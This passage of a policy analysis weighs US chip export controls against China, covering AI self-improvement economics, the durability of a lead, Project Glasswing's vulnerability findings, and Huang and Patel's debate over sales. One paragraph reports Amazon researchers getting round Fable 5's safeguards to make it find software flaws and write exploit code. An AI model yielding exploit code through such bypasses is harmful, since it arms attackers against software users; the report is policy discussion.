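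The higher estimate isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1, the point at which labour and compute stop being good substitutes. The difference may not matter much in practice, because with *a* = 0.5 an *s* of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 330 times the starting output. An *s* near zero would matter a great deal, but Forethought's observation about the past decade counts against it.

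### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index. Better models speed up the research that makes software more efficient, and more efficient software produces better models. The loop sustains itself if each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

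To find the threshold, the paper assumes that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year, so a 1% rise in effort eventually yields a 1% rise in efficiency. It also estimates that a model gains 6.5 points on the index each time efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. To meet the threshold, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

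The actual effect seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on productivity. That is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably not sustaining itself over that period. They also think the effect is growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

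The threshold is just as uncertain, because the paper cites estimates of software progress ranging from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold progress and the same growth in effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the reported 9%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration very loose. They find no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

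One experiment suggests that extra AI agents soon add little to research. METR researchers had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements. If the progress of better agents levelled off in the same way, a country with five times as many agents doing AI research would gain little from most of them. But the result comes from a single run on a narrow task.

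The newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is somewhat more favourable to an explosion. Its model holds chips and human researchers fixed and separates two kinds of progress. AI can learn to do more research tasks, or it can do more work per unit of compute on tasks it already does. An explosion needs both, because a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more tasks if AI only learned new ones, and the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research if AI only became more efficient.

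Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI takes over new tasks. He estimates efficiency gains mainly from the fall in compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. Each kind of progress needs a return above 1 to keep up with the growing difficulty of research. His baseline estimates are 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

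Efficiency was the limiting factor in 80% of the simulations. In those simulations, research capacity eventually becomes proportional to the stock of chips, so a country with a fifth of the chips would have a fifth of the capacity. When the limit is instead the tasks left to people, capacity depends on the number of human researchers, and extra chips hardly help. The stock of chips affects only how fast a software explosion goes, so denying China chips could delay one there but not prevent it.

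### What would strengthen or weaken the case for denial

The case for denial would be stronger if researchers showed that important discoveries depend on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, or that the best new methods work only at that size. Chinese labs could not then make up for a shortage of chips with better software, whether they developed it or stole it. But the same findings would make a sudden software explosion less likely, and so would also make the decisive advantage that some supporters of denial expect less likely. Progress would keep depending on new chips, so the United States would have to maintain its controls for years.

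Proof that AI can speed up its own development would also strengthen the case for denying China chips, if American labs could keep their methods secret and large numbers of AI researchers could work without much duplication. A fivefold advantage in chips could then grow into a lead of years. But Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, if no bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half. New chips take months to install, so the outcome would depend largely on the chips each country had at the start. A ban introduced after the acceleration began would therefore do little, while one introduced two years earlier could have cut China's compute substantially.

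American labs would have another advantage because they could use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in one version of their model but don't estimate its strength. Denying China chips would weaken the loop there, because a successful Chinese lab could have the money for foreign chips but no lawful way to buy them.

Evidence that AI agents quickly run out of useful experiments, as they did on NanoGPT, would weaken the case for denying China chips. So would evidence that people remain the bottleneck, especially if China has plenty of good researchers. Widespread theft or copying would weaken it most, by cutting a lead of years to weeks, though America could still run more copies of each model. If small experiments turned out to be enough, the case would weaken less, because Chinese labs would need fewer chips for experiments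 but would still need chips to run their AI researchers.

The companies could settle some of this by publishing how they divide their compute between experiments, final training runs and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much goes to AI researchers. OpenAI has disclosed only that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, not the starting share.

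## Whether arriving first gives a lasting advantage

The value of a lead in AI depends on what a country can do before others catch up, and how much of that they can't later undo. People who want to deny China chips because they expect AGI soon often assume that arriving first brings a decisive advantage, meaning one so large and lasting that rivals cannot undo it. The United States already leads in the quality of its best models, in AI revenue and in the number of model copies it can run, but none of these smaller leads has let it dictate to China.

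These leads don't always go together. A company can keep its customers after a rival has matched its model, and a country with slightly worse models but far more chips may get more work out of AI. A company or country can also have the best model in the world for a year and do little with it.

### What a 12-month lead amounts to

If a measure of capability doubles every four months, a developer that is *L* months ahead of its rival scores 2^(*L*/4) times as high at any given date. A 12-month lead means a score 8 times as high, and a 24-month lead, the top of Anthropic's range for 2028, means one 64 times as high. One measure, METR's estimate of the length of the tasks that models can complete, grew at least that fast between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026.

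The factor depends heavily on the pace of progress. A 12-month lead would be a factor of about 4,000 if AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to one month, but only 1.4 if progress slowed and the doubling time rose to two years. People who expect recursive self-improvement therefore have a reason to care about leads that would otherwise look trivial.

But a model that can do 16-hour tasks on METR's scale isn't necessarily eight times as useful as one that can do 2-hour tasks, because people can often divide a long job into short ones and check the results as they go. If they can't divide the job, the better model may be the only useful one. Many jobs also require only a certain level of ability. Once both countries' models can find a particular flaw in a bank's software, it hardly matters for that job that one of them could also find flaws that are much harder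 to find.

Work that AI can't speed up limits the gain further. For example, a new drone might take a year to develop, with half the time spent on design and half on building and flying prototypes. A model that makes design eight times as fast would cut the project from 12 months to just under 7, making it only 1.8 times as fast overall. No model could get it below 6 months without also speeding up the prototype work.

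### Turning a lead into power

Hacking is probably the quickest way to use a better model, because it needs little reorganisation, and it could produce results within weeks. But a break-in is useful only until the victim notices it or fixes the flaw, so an attacker has to keep finding new ways in. To gain something permanent, a government would have to use the access, for example to steal designs or disable an enemy's defences at the start of a war.

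Faster research takes longer to produce results outside software. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, which would spread a lead in AI to other technologies. The effect on AI itself could appear within months because the experiments run on computers. But a better chip design still needs a factory to make it, and a new factory takes years to build.

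Military use lies somewhere in between. Anthropic's claim that a government could field new capabilities within weeks is plausible for software that runs on equipment the army already has. New weapons would take longer, because they need factories and soldiers have to learn how to use them. The army also needs access to the model, and Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* points out that private companies have most of the ability to develop advanced models. An American company can therefore be ahead without the American military getting the full benefit. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations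 in Iran.

China's nuclear weapons make a decisive military advantage much harder to gain, because China could deter a country with far better AI as long as some of the weapons would survive an attack. That country would have to find and destroy China's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down nearly every missile. The sensors and interceptors needed would take years to build, even if AI designed them overnight. Technological superiority has also failed to win smaller wars. The United States had an overwhelming technological advantage over the Taliban for twenty years, but the Taliban still regained control of Afghanistan.

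Economic growth is the slowest route to a lasting advantage. Suppose AGI adds 10 percentage points to a country's annual growth, which would be extraordinary, and China gets it a year after the United States. The American economy would end up about 10% larger, relative to China's, than if both had got it at the same time. That gain could last indefinitely, but it would not let the United States dominate China. For that, a one-year lead would have to bring far faster growth or block China's growth altogether.

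### Mythos Preview and the repair of software

In April 2026 Anthropic used a lead for defence. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so that important software could be repaired before other developers had similar models. Anthropic warned that this would happen soon and that some of those developers might be less careful.

The model quickly found more flaws than people could deal with. According to Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In open-source software, Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic calculated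 that if the same share of the rest proved serious, the model had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in open-source code.

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck, and planned in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support towards those steps. Firefox's makers had shown that a well-staffed team can work quickly, but progress elsewhere was poor. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details outsiders would need to check.

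Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in a June 2026 interview that China was eight months behind, and said the gap might grow to 12 or 15 months (Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*). By that rough estimate, counting from April 2026, software makers would have until between December 2026 and July 2027 to fix flaws. After that, he expects a Chinese lab to release a model as capable as Mythos with open weights, which any criminal organisation could use without safeguards. Many companies take months to install updates, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is on machines that haven't been updated.

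Project Glasswing shows how a temporary lead can do lasting good without being decisive, because software flaws repaired during the lead stay repaired after others catch up. But repairs to widely used software protect Chinese users as well as American ones, and they remove flaws that American spies could have exploited. If chip denial lengthened the lead by six months, software makers would have six more months for repairs, which would be useful even if the United States later lost its lead.

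### Why a lead might not last

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely based on a stolen American design. The monopoly gave the United States an enormous military advantage but did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Mallaby also argues that a monopoly can be dangerous in itself, since the only country ever to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had any. He thinks somewhat more capable Chinese AI might even make war less likely.

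Supporters of a decisive advantage can reply that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could design its own successor. Mallaby uses the term "singularity delusion" for their belief that it is "game over" once a model can do this, because nobody will ever catch up with the leader. He expects every institution that adopts AI to argue about supervision, customers' data and who pays when something goes wrong, and he doesn't think more intelligent models will end those arguments. His objection is stronger for companies and governments in peacetime than for an army that thinks it is about to lose a war. It is also weaker for the AI labs, which have already handed much of their own research to AI.

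Jeffrey Ding's criticism of Anthropic comes from a wider theory about how technology changes the ranking of great powers. In his 2024 book, he argues that technologies with very broad uses, such as electricity and computers, pay off only after many ordinary industries have reorganised around them. The country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads the technology most widely, even if another country invented it or makes the best version. He rejects the common idea that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. Ding thinks spreading a technology depends above all on having many competent engineers, more than on a few brilliant inventors.

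In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A hundred years later, Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because American businesses made much wider use of computers.

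The theory is persuasive about long-term growth, but it rests on a few historical cases in which change took decades. It is less useful for thinking about a sudden cyberattack, or about whether AI that can do an engineer's job could make up for a shortage of engineers. Chips still matter under this theory because, as Mallaby points out, a country needs data centres and power to use AI throughout its economy. If wide adoption decides the outcome, a shortage of chips could hurt China more by limiting how many businesses can use AI than by delaying its best model. But the shortage would have to last as long as adoption takes, which gives China time to make more chips of its own.

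Anthropic's account is closer to Ding's than the company's reputation suggests. It denies that there is a finish line and describes a competition on four fronts: the capability of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. Anthropic considers capability the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. This is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's remark that the "game over" view is particularly strong at the company. But Anthropic also believes that an advantage in compute can grow into a durable lead, so it expects the United States to stay ahead if the country keeps making the effort.

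A lasting advantage over weaker countries is easier to imagine. Segal thinks middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself and development keeps requiring huge amounts of compute, energy and money. He counts China as one of the two leading AI powers. AGI might therefore leave the United States and China permanently ahead of everyone else without giving either a decisive advantage over the other.

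Rivals can also protect themselves without catching up. A government that fears better hackers can disconnect its most important systems from the internet, and one that fears for its missiles can build more of them or keep them moving. These measures are expensive, but they reduce what the leader can do with its lead.

### Guarding models as well as chips

A Chinese lab can match an American model by developing its own or by copying the American one, so its lag is whichever of these takes less time:

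lag = min(*D*, *C*)

Let *D* be the time the lab needs to develop an equal model independently and *C* the time it needs to copy one. The lag is the shorter of the two. Suppose chip denial raises *D* from 8 months to 20. If copying takes 24 months, the lag grows from 8 months to 20. If copying takes 5 months, the lag stays at 5 months, and only better protection of American models can lengthen it.

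This is too simple in one respect, because copying also takes chips. Anthropic argues that a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to distil a model effectively, so a severe shortage would raise *C* as well. Even a lab with a perfect copy would need chips to run it.

Stealing a model's weights is the most complete way to copy it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours, so a theft could erase a year's lead in an afternoon. Ordinary users receive only the model's answers, but a lab can train an imitation on those answers, a process called distillation. Protecting weights therefore depends mainly on security at the labs, while preventing distillation means deciding who may use the models and how.

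In June 2026 the American government tried to restrict the use of AI models directly. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model, Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either version. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on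 access to an AI model.

Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by getting round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, defending the order, described this as enabling a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic's tests were sound, a Chinese model could already do everything in the Amazon report, so the order didn't deny China any of those capabilities.

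The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised to give the government early access to important new models and to report serious misuse. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no criteria for judging either. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

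The order was poorly targeted as a way to protect an American lead over China, because it treated a British programmer and a Chinese military lab alike. R Street, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that export controls on online models can't work at all. Officials can trace chips by serial number and visit the buildings that house them. A user of an online model needs little more than an email address, can disguise their location, and can ask an American friend to forward the answers. By this reasoning, chips are better to control even if models matter more. In practice the difference is smaller, since chip inspectors have allegedly mistaken dummy servers for real ones, and labs can often spot large-scale distillation because it takes thousands of accounts and millions of requests.

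Controls on access also have a weak legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules for foreigners inside the United States apply to the "release" of technology. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The government could argue that access amounts to a release because it allows distillation, but the same rules exempt the finished form of ordinary software, which skilled people can also take apart to learn how it works. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the weights much better, but that strict controls on them would shut out many of the foreign researchers on whom American labs depend.

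The rule BIS issued in November 2026 covers remote access to chips and servers, not to models. Unlike the June order, a policy for protecting models would have labs guard their weights against spies, check the identity of their largest customers and close accounts that seem to be distilling their models. If China can copy American models within a few months, such measures could lengthen the lead more than another round of chip controls. They would also lose fewer foreign sales than cutting off every user abroad, which R Street warns will encourage other countries to build their own AI.

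## Whether short timelines can favour market share instead

Someone can believe that the next few years will decide the competition over AI and still want the United States to sell China more chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument in April 2026. If the coming years are critical, he said, then those are the years in which the world's models should be built on American technology. This is a reason to sell to China only if the sales help the United States quickly, and by more than they help Chinese AI.

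### Market share as the measure of winning

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, defined the market-share strategy at a conference in September 2025. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, he described the race as a contest over the whole "stack" of chips, models and applications, which America wins if most of the world uses its stack. "The metric is market share," he said. He suggested tracking how many tokens each country's technology processes, but that would be hard, especially for Chinese systems.

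David Sacks, who was Krishnan's boss, summed up his attitude to American technology companies as "let them cook". He applied this to China too, because he preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more selective. It aimed to export American hardware, models and software as a package to allies and partners, but to keep advanced computing power from adversaries. Krishnan's metric fits both approaches, because it doesn't specify whether customers in China should count as much as customers in other foreign countries.

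Dario Amodei had argued at the same conference earlier that afternoon that selling chips to China defeats the purpose of the strategy, because even older American chips help Chinese companies improve the models with which they compete for users worldwide. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress.

Amodei was worried about Chinese models, which already compete abroad, whereas Krishnan was trying to prevent competition from Chinese chips, which are still scarce outside China. These are separate markets, so if an Indian company runs Alibaba's Qwen model on Nvidia chips, the chips add to America's market share and the model adds to China's. In his congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) noted that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers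 share models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. American companies still earn far more from their models.

### What sales to China could achieve

Huang explained the commercial case in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (May 2025). A computing platform with many users attracts developers, whose programs attract more users. Nvidia's platform is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their code on its chips. Huang said that half the world's AI developers are in China. If they can't buy Nvidia chips, they will write for Huawei's. Chinese labs also release many of the best open models, so he feared that developers in India, Africa and the Middle East would eventually find that these free models worked best on Chinese hardware.

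This kind of lock-in, where a technology becomes hard to leave once software and skills depend on it, does exist. Tom's Hardware reports that developers find CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, much less mature and harder to use. These difficulties raise their costs. But the largest AI companies can afford to switch. Patel pointed out to Huang that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work, and that buyers in poorer countries want models that run well out of the box.

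DeepSeek's V4 model has since provided a partial test of Huang's warning to Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to optimise the model for its chips. However, DeepSeek released the weights in standard formats that also work with CUDA-based software, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers outside China can therefore still use the model on Nvidia chips.

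Chinese developers might also not stay locked in to Nvidia even if they could get all the Nvidia chips they wanted. Chan notes that Huawei has made its 950PR chip more compatible with CUDA, which makes switching easier. The world's compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the chips installed today will make up only about 16% of the total in two years, and owners will soon be choosing most of their hardware afresh. Their software and skills will tie them to Nvidia for longer than the old chips will.

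Revenue from selling chips to China would arrive sooner, but it is doubtful that Nvidia needs it to pay for research. Huang valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, and said that the 2025 ban on the H20 had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and give up $15 billion of sales. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and it forecast $130 billion for the next quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre chips to China. A $50 billion market is worth $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 10% of that forecast, and Nvidia would have to share it with Huawei. Nvidia would hardly have returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*, 2026) if it had been short of money for research.

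The government also reduces this benefit by taking a share of the revenue. In 2025 it allowed H20 sales on condition that Nvidia hand over 15%, according to The Star's *Huawei bypasses Nvidia AI chips in touting key breakthrough for China* (2025), and it takes 25% under the H200 arrangement. Axios observes that this is an odd way to help American companies build faster.

Krishnan's argument about Huawei is harder to dismiss. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise by at least 60% in 2026, to about $12 billion. Some of that money would presumably have gone to Nvidia in an open market.

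For now, though, Huawei can sell every chip it makes. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it could not meet demand even in China and so had no plan for a full expansion abroad (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. Competition from Nvidia would therefore lower Huawei's prices before it reduced the number of chips Huawei sold. Lower profits could leave Huawei with less to spend on design and production, but this would take years to affect its output, and the Chinese government could make up the difference.

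### Chinese chipmaking before and after the controls

The usual objection to denying China chips is that it speeds up indigenisation, China's replacement of foreign chips and chipmaking equipment with its own. Anthropic replies that China was trying to do this anyway. There is evidence for both claims. China founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan argues that American restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and the Biden administration's controls followed in 2022 and 2023. Beijing then prioritised self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain, including chipmaking equipment.

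Since then, SMIC has begun testing a Chinese deep ultraviolet lithography machine, the older type. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it is probably years from commercial use. Chinese manufacturers also aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within a year or two. None of this shows how much China would have achieved without the controls. The restrictions on machines have slowed its factories while giving it a reason to build more of them. Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

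Sales figures show more clearly that Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, a figure he repeated in the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41%, according to the research firm IDC. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026, from which one can calculate most of those for a year earlier.

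| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | More than 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All graphics processors (GPUs), including Nvidia's | About 1.3 million | 991,000 |
| All other AI chips, including Huawei's | About 570,000 | 1.02 million |
| Total | About 1.9 million | 2.01 million |

Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, but the total number of chips still rose by about 5% because Chinese suppliers more than filled the gap. However, Nvidia's lawful sales had been largely H20s. Epoch AI estimates that the average Huawei chip made in 2026 has about four times the H20's processing power, though the H20's fast memory makes it good at running models. Replacing H20s is much easier than replacing H200s, which have about 1.7 times the processing power of Huawei's average chip.

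Sources also disagree about Nvidia's remaining share. IDC puts it at 34%, but one Tom's Hardware headline put it at zero. Xu has claimed that Huawei already outsells Nvidia in China, while conceding that Nvidia's figures are hard to obtain (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Licensed H200s can account for few of the 678,000 chips, since they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

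Beijing caused part of Nvidia's decline. In September 2025 it told Chinese technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and it now requires them to seek approval to import even the chips that Washington allows. By the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was already steering buyers towards Huawei. Axios suggested that Beijing may have accepted Krishnan's argument and was protecting Huawei's revenue.

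If so, Krishnan was right about the mechanism, but his policy is unlikely to work. A government that wants to protect Huawei will approve imports mainly where Huawei can't meet the demand. Those sales take the least business from Huawei and add the most to China's compute.

### How short timelines discount the slow effects

Lock-in and indigenisation both take years to matter, so a belief in short timelines reduces the weight of each. Suppose the benefit of lock-in grows steadily from zero today to its full size in ten years. Someone who counts only the first three years counts just 9% of the ten-year total. If the harm from faster indigenisation grows in the same way, that person should discount it by just as much. A supporter of denial who dismisses lock-in as too slow therefore can't also fear that chip sales will strengthen China in the 2030s. Nor can Huang claim credit for benefits that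 arrive in the 2030s while dismissing the near-term danger.

The discount assumes that what happens after AGI arrives doesn't matter for this choice. That would be true if the first country to have AGI gained a decisive advantage. If it gained only a temporary lead, the competition would continue, and chipmakers might still get money and influence from other countries whose economies relied on their chips.

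But AGI would weaken lock-in. Leaving CUDA is expensive mostly because skilled programmers have to rewrite and test a lot of code, and AGI by definition could do that work. A company with AGI and enough compute to run it could move its software to another chip much more cheaply than today. AGI could also help China's chip designers, but it could not quickly build them a factory. So even if the years after AGI matter, short timelines reduce the value of lock-in more than the value of being able to make chips.

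### Patel and Huang on the critical years

Patel told Huang that he didn't know whether selling chips to China was a good idea and was playing devil's advocate. His example was Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that finds software flaws. He said China could eventually train such a model, but America's greater compute had allowed an American lab to train one first and give software makers time to repair their products. More compute would let China train one sooner and run more copies of it. He accepted that China might one day manufacture more chips than anyone else, but said "there are these few critical years."

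Huang asked Patel which years he meant, and Patel said the next few, because of the cyberattacks that the coming models would make possible. Huang answered that in that case "all of the world's AI models" had to be built on the American stack during those years. When Patel asked how that would stop China from launching attacks with a more capable model, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way."

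They meant different things by "critical". Patel meant that dangerous abilities would appear and that it mattered who had them first, while Huang meant that developers would choose a platform and stay with it. Both could be true of the same few years, but the choice of platform does not reduce the danger Patel described. If a Chinese lab is the first to find the flaws in a bank's software, the lab's use of Nvidia chips does not make the bank safer. Huang agreed that such an outcome would be bad and said the United States should prevent it by staying ahead and by talking to Chinese researchers about what not to use AI for.

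Huang's conclusion follows only if selling to China would change which technology the world uses during the critical years. Those sales would change little outside China. Huawei's 2026 output has about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and the company can't meet demand at home. Its published plans don't suggest a rapid change. The Ascend 980, due in 2029, would do 7.2 quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second, against 17.5 quadrillion for the Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2026. Most of the world outside China will probably use American chips until the end of the decade whatever Washington decides about China, because there will be few others to buy.

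Within China, sales could make a real difference to which chips developers use. But the United States would have to benefit from that choice before the critical years were over, and the benefit would have to outweigh the extra compute China gained. The benefits Huang named were jobs, taxes, technical leadership and Chinese developers' contributions to software that Americans also use. The last is more than a commercial benefit, since open Chinese research helps American labs. But by Huang's account, China's open models were already built on Nvidia's technology in April 2026, after three and a half years of controls.

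Patel compared Nvidia with Tesla and Apple, which sold excellent products in China for years without preventing Chinese companies from making successful cars and phones. Huang replied that a driver can easily change brands, while computing platforms such as the x86 processors in most PCs are hard to replace. He is right about that difference, but a government that wants domestic chips for strategic reasons will tolerate more inconvenience than a driver would.

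They also disagreed about how well Chinese chips would sell abroad. Patel thought chips made at 7 nanometres would have trouble competing with Nvidia chips made at 1.6. Huang said transistors matter less than people think. By his figures, better transistors brought a gain of only about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, while the whole system became 50 times better, mostly through design and software. That supports his view that China can improve its chips without the newest machines. But it also suggests that Nvidia's lead comes largely from its own engineering, which it would keep even if it lost Chinese customers for a few years.

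Huang still wanted American labs to get Nvidia's newest chips first and in the greatest numbers, and complained that Patel treated any sale as a disaster. Patel said he was claiming only that each additional chip helps China, not that some threshold would be fatal. Huang asked him to admit that each additional sale also helps the American technology industry. Patel would not agree, and Huang never quite acknowledged the harm Patel described. Any comparison of the two policies has to count both that harm and the benefit to American industry.

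### Whether China can replace Nvidia and still need it

Huang claimed that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better, but also that China would do the same things with or without those chips. Patel accused him of making "two different statements". Huang saw no contradiction, because people who can't get something better will use what is available.

His two statements can both be true. Suppose that Nvidia sells China chips with total compute *N*, and that the compute Chinese customers get from Huawei falls by a fraction *σ* of that amount. China's compute then rises by

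(1 − *σ*) × *N*

while Huawei loses sales worth *σ* × *N* of compute. If *σ* is 1, every Nvidia chip replaces an equal amount of Huawei's computing power. The sales then give China no extra compute and take business from Huawei, just as Huang claims. If *σ* is 0, the sales add their full computing power to China's total and don't reduce Huawei's sales at all.

So Patel's charge of inconsistency fails, but it shows that Huang's case depends on *σ* being close to 1. Huang didn't maintain that position throughout the interview. When Patel said that better chips meant more compute, Huang first replied that they were simply easier to program, then said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

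*σ* has an upper limit because Nvidia can't displace more compute than Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers produce. The Institute for Progress estimated that the million chips that the January 2026 rule could allow would have about four times the computing power of China's own output that year. On that estimate, *σ* could have been at most 0.25, even if Chinese buyers had refused every domestic chip. Epoch AI's later and much higher estimate of Huawei's output, 880,000 H100-equivalents, would raise the limit to about 0.9 if the million chips were H200s, but *σ* would reach that only if Chinese buyers stopped buying from Huawei altogether.

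*σ* is probably close to zero today. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so if a lab buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, the Huawei chip goes to the next company in the queue. Huang cited Huawei's largest year ever as evidence that China could make enough chips. Huawei's 2025 revenue was more than 880 billion yuan, which *Huawei nears record revenue amid ongoing US export controls* (Lim, 2026) describes as close to a record. That figure includes phones and other products, so it is poor evidence of how many AI chips Huawei can make.

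Over a longer period *σ* could rise considerably. If Nvidia had free access to China for ten years, Huawei might earn less and make far fewer chips. The market-share case is therefore strongest for someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s and believes that Beijing would allow the sales. If AGI arrives in 2028, the same sales would mostly add to the compute Chinese labs have by then.

### Selling to China when chips are scarce

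If Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, a sale to China may leave a customer elsewhere without them. Huang told Patel that demand then exceeded supply, but that no supply-chain shortage would last more than two or three years. Nvidia has been spending heavily to end the shortages. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the increase since July, when the total was $279 billion, mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It expects to use only $69 billion of the $390 billion by late January 2027.

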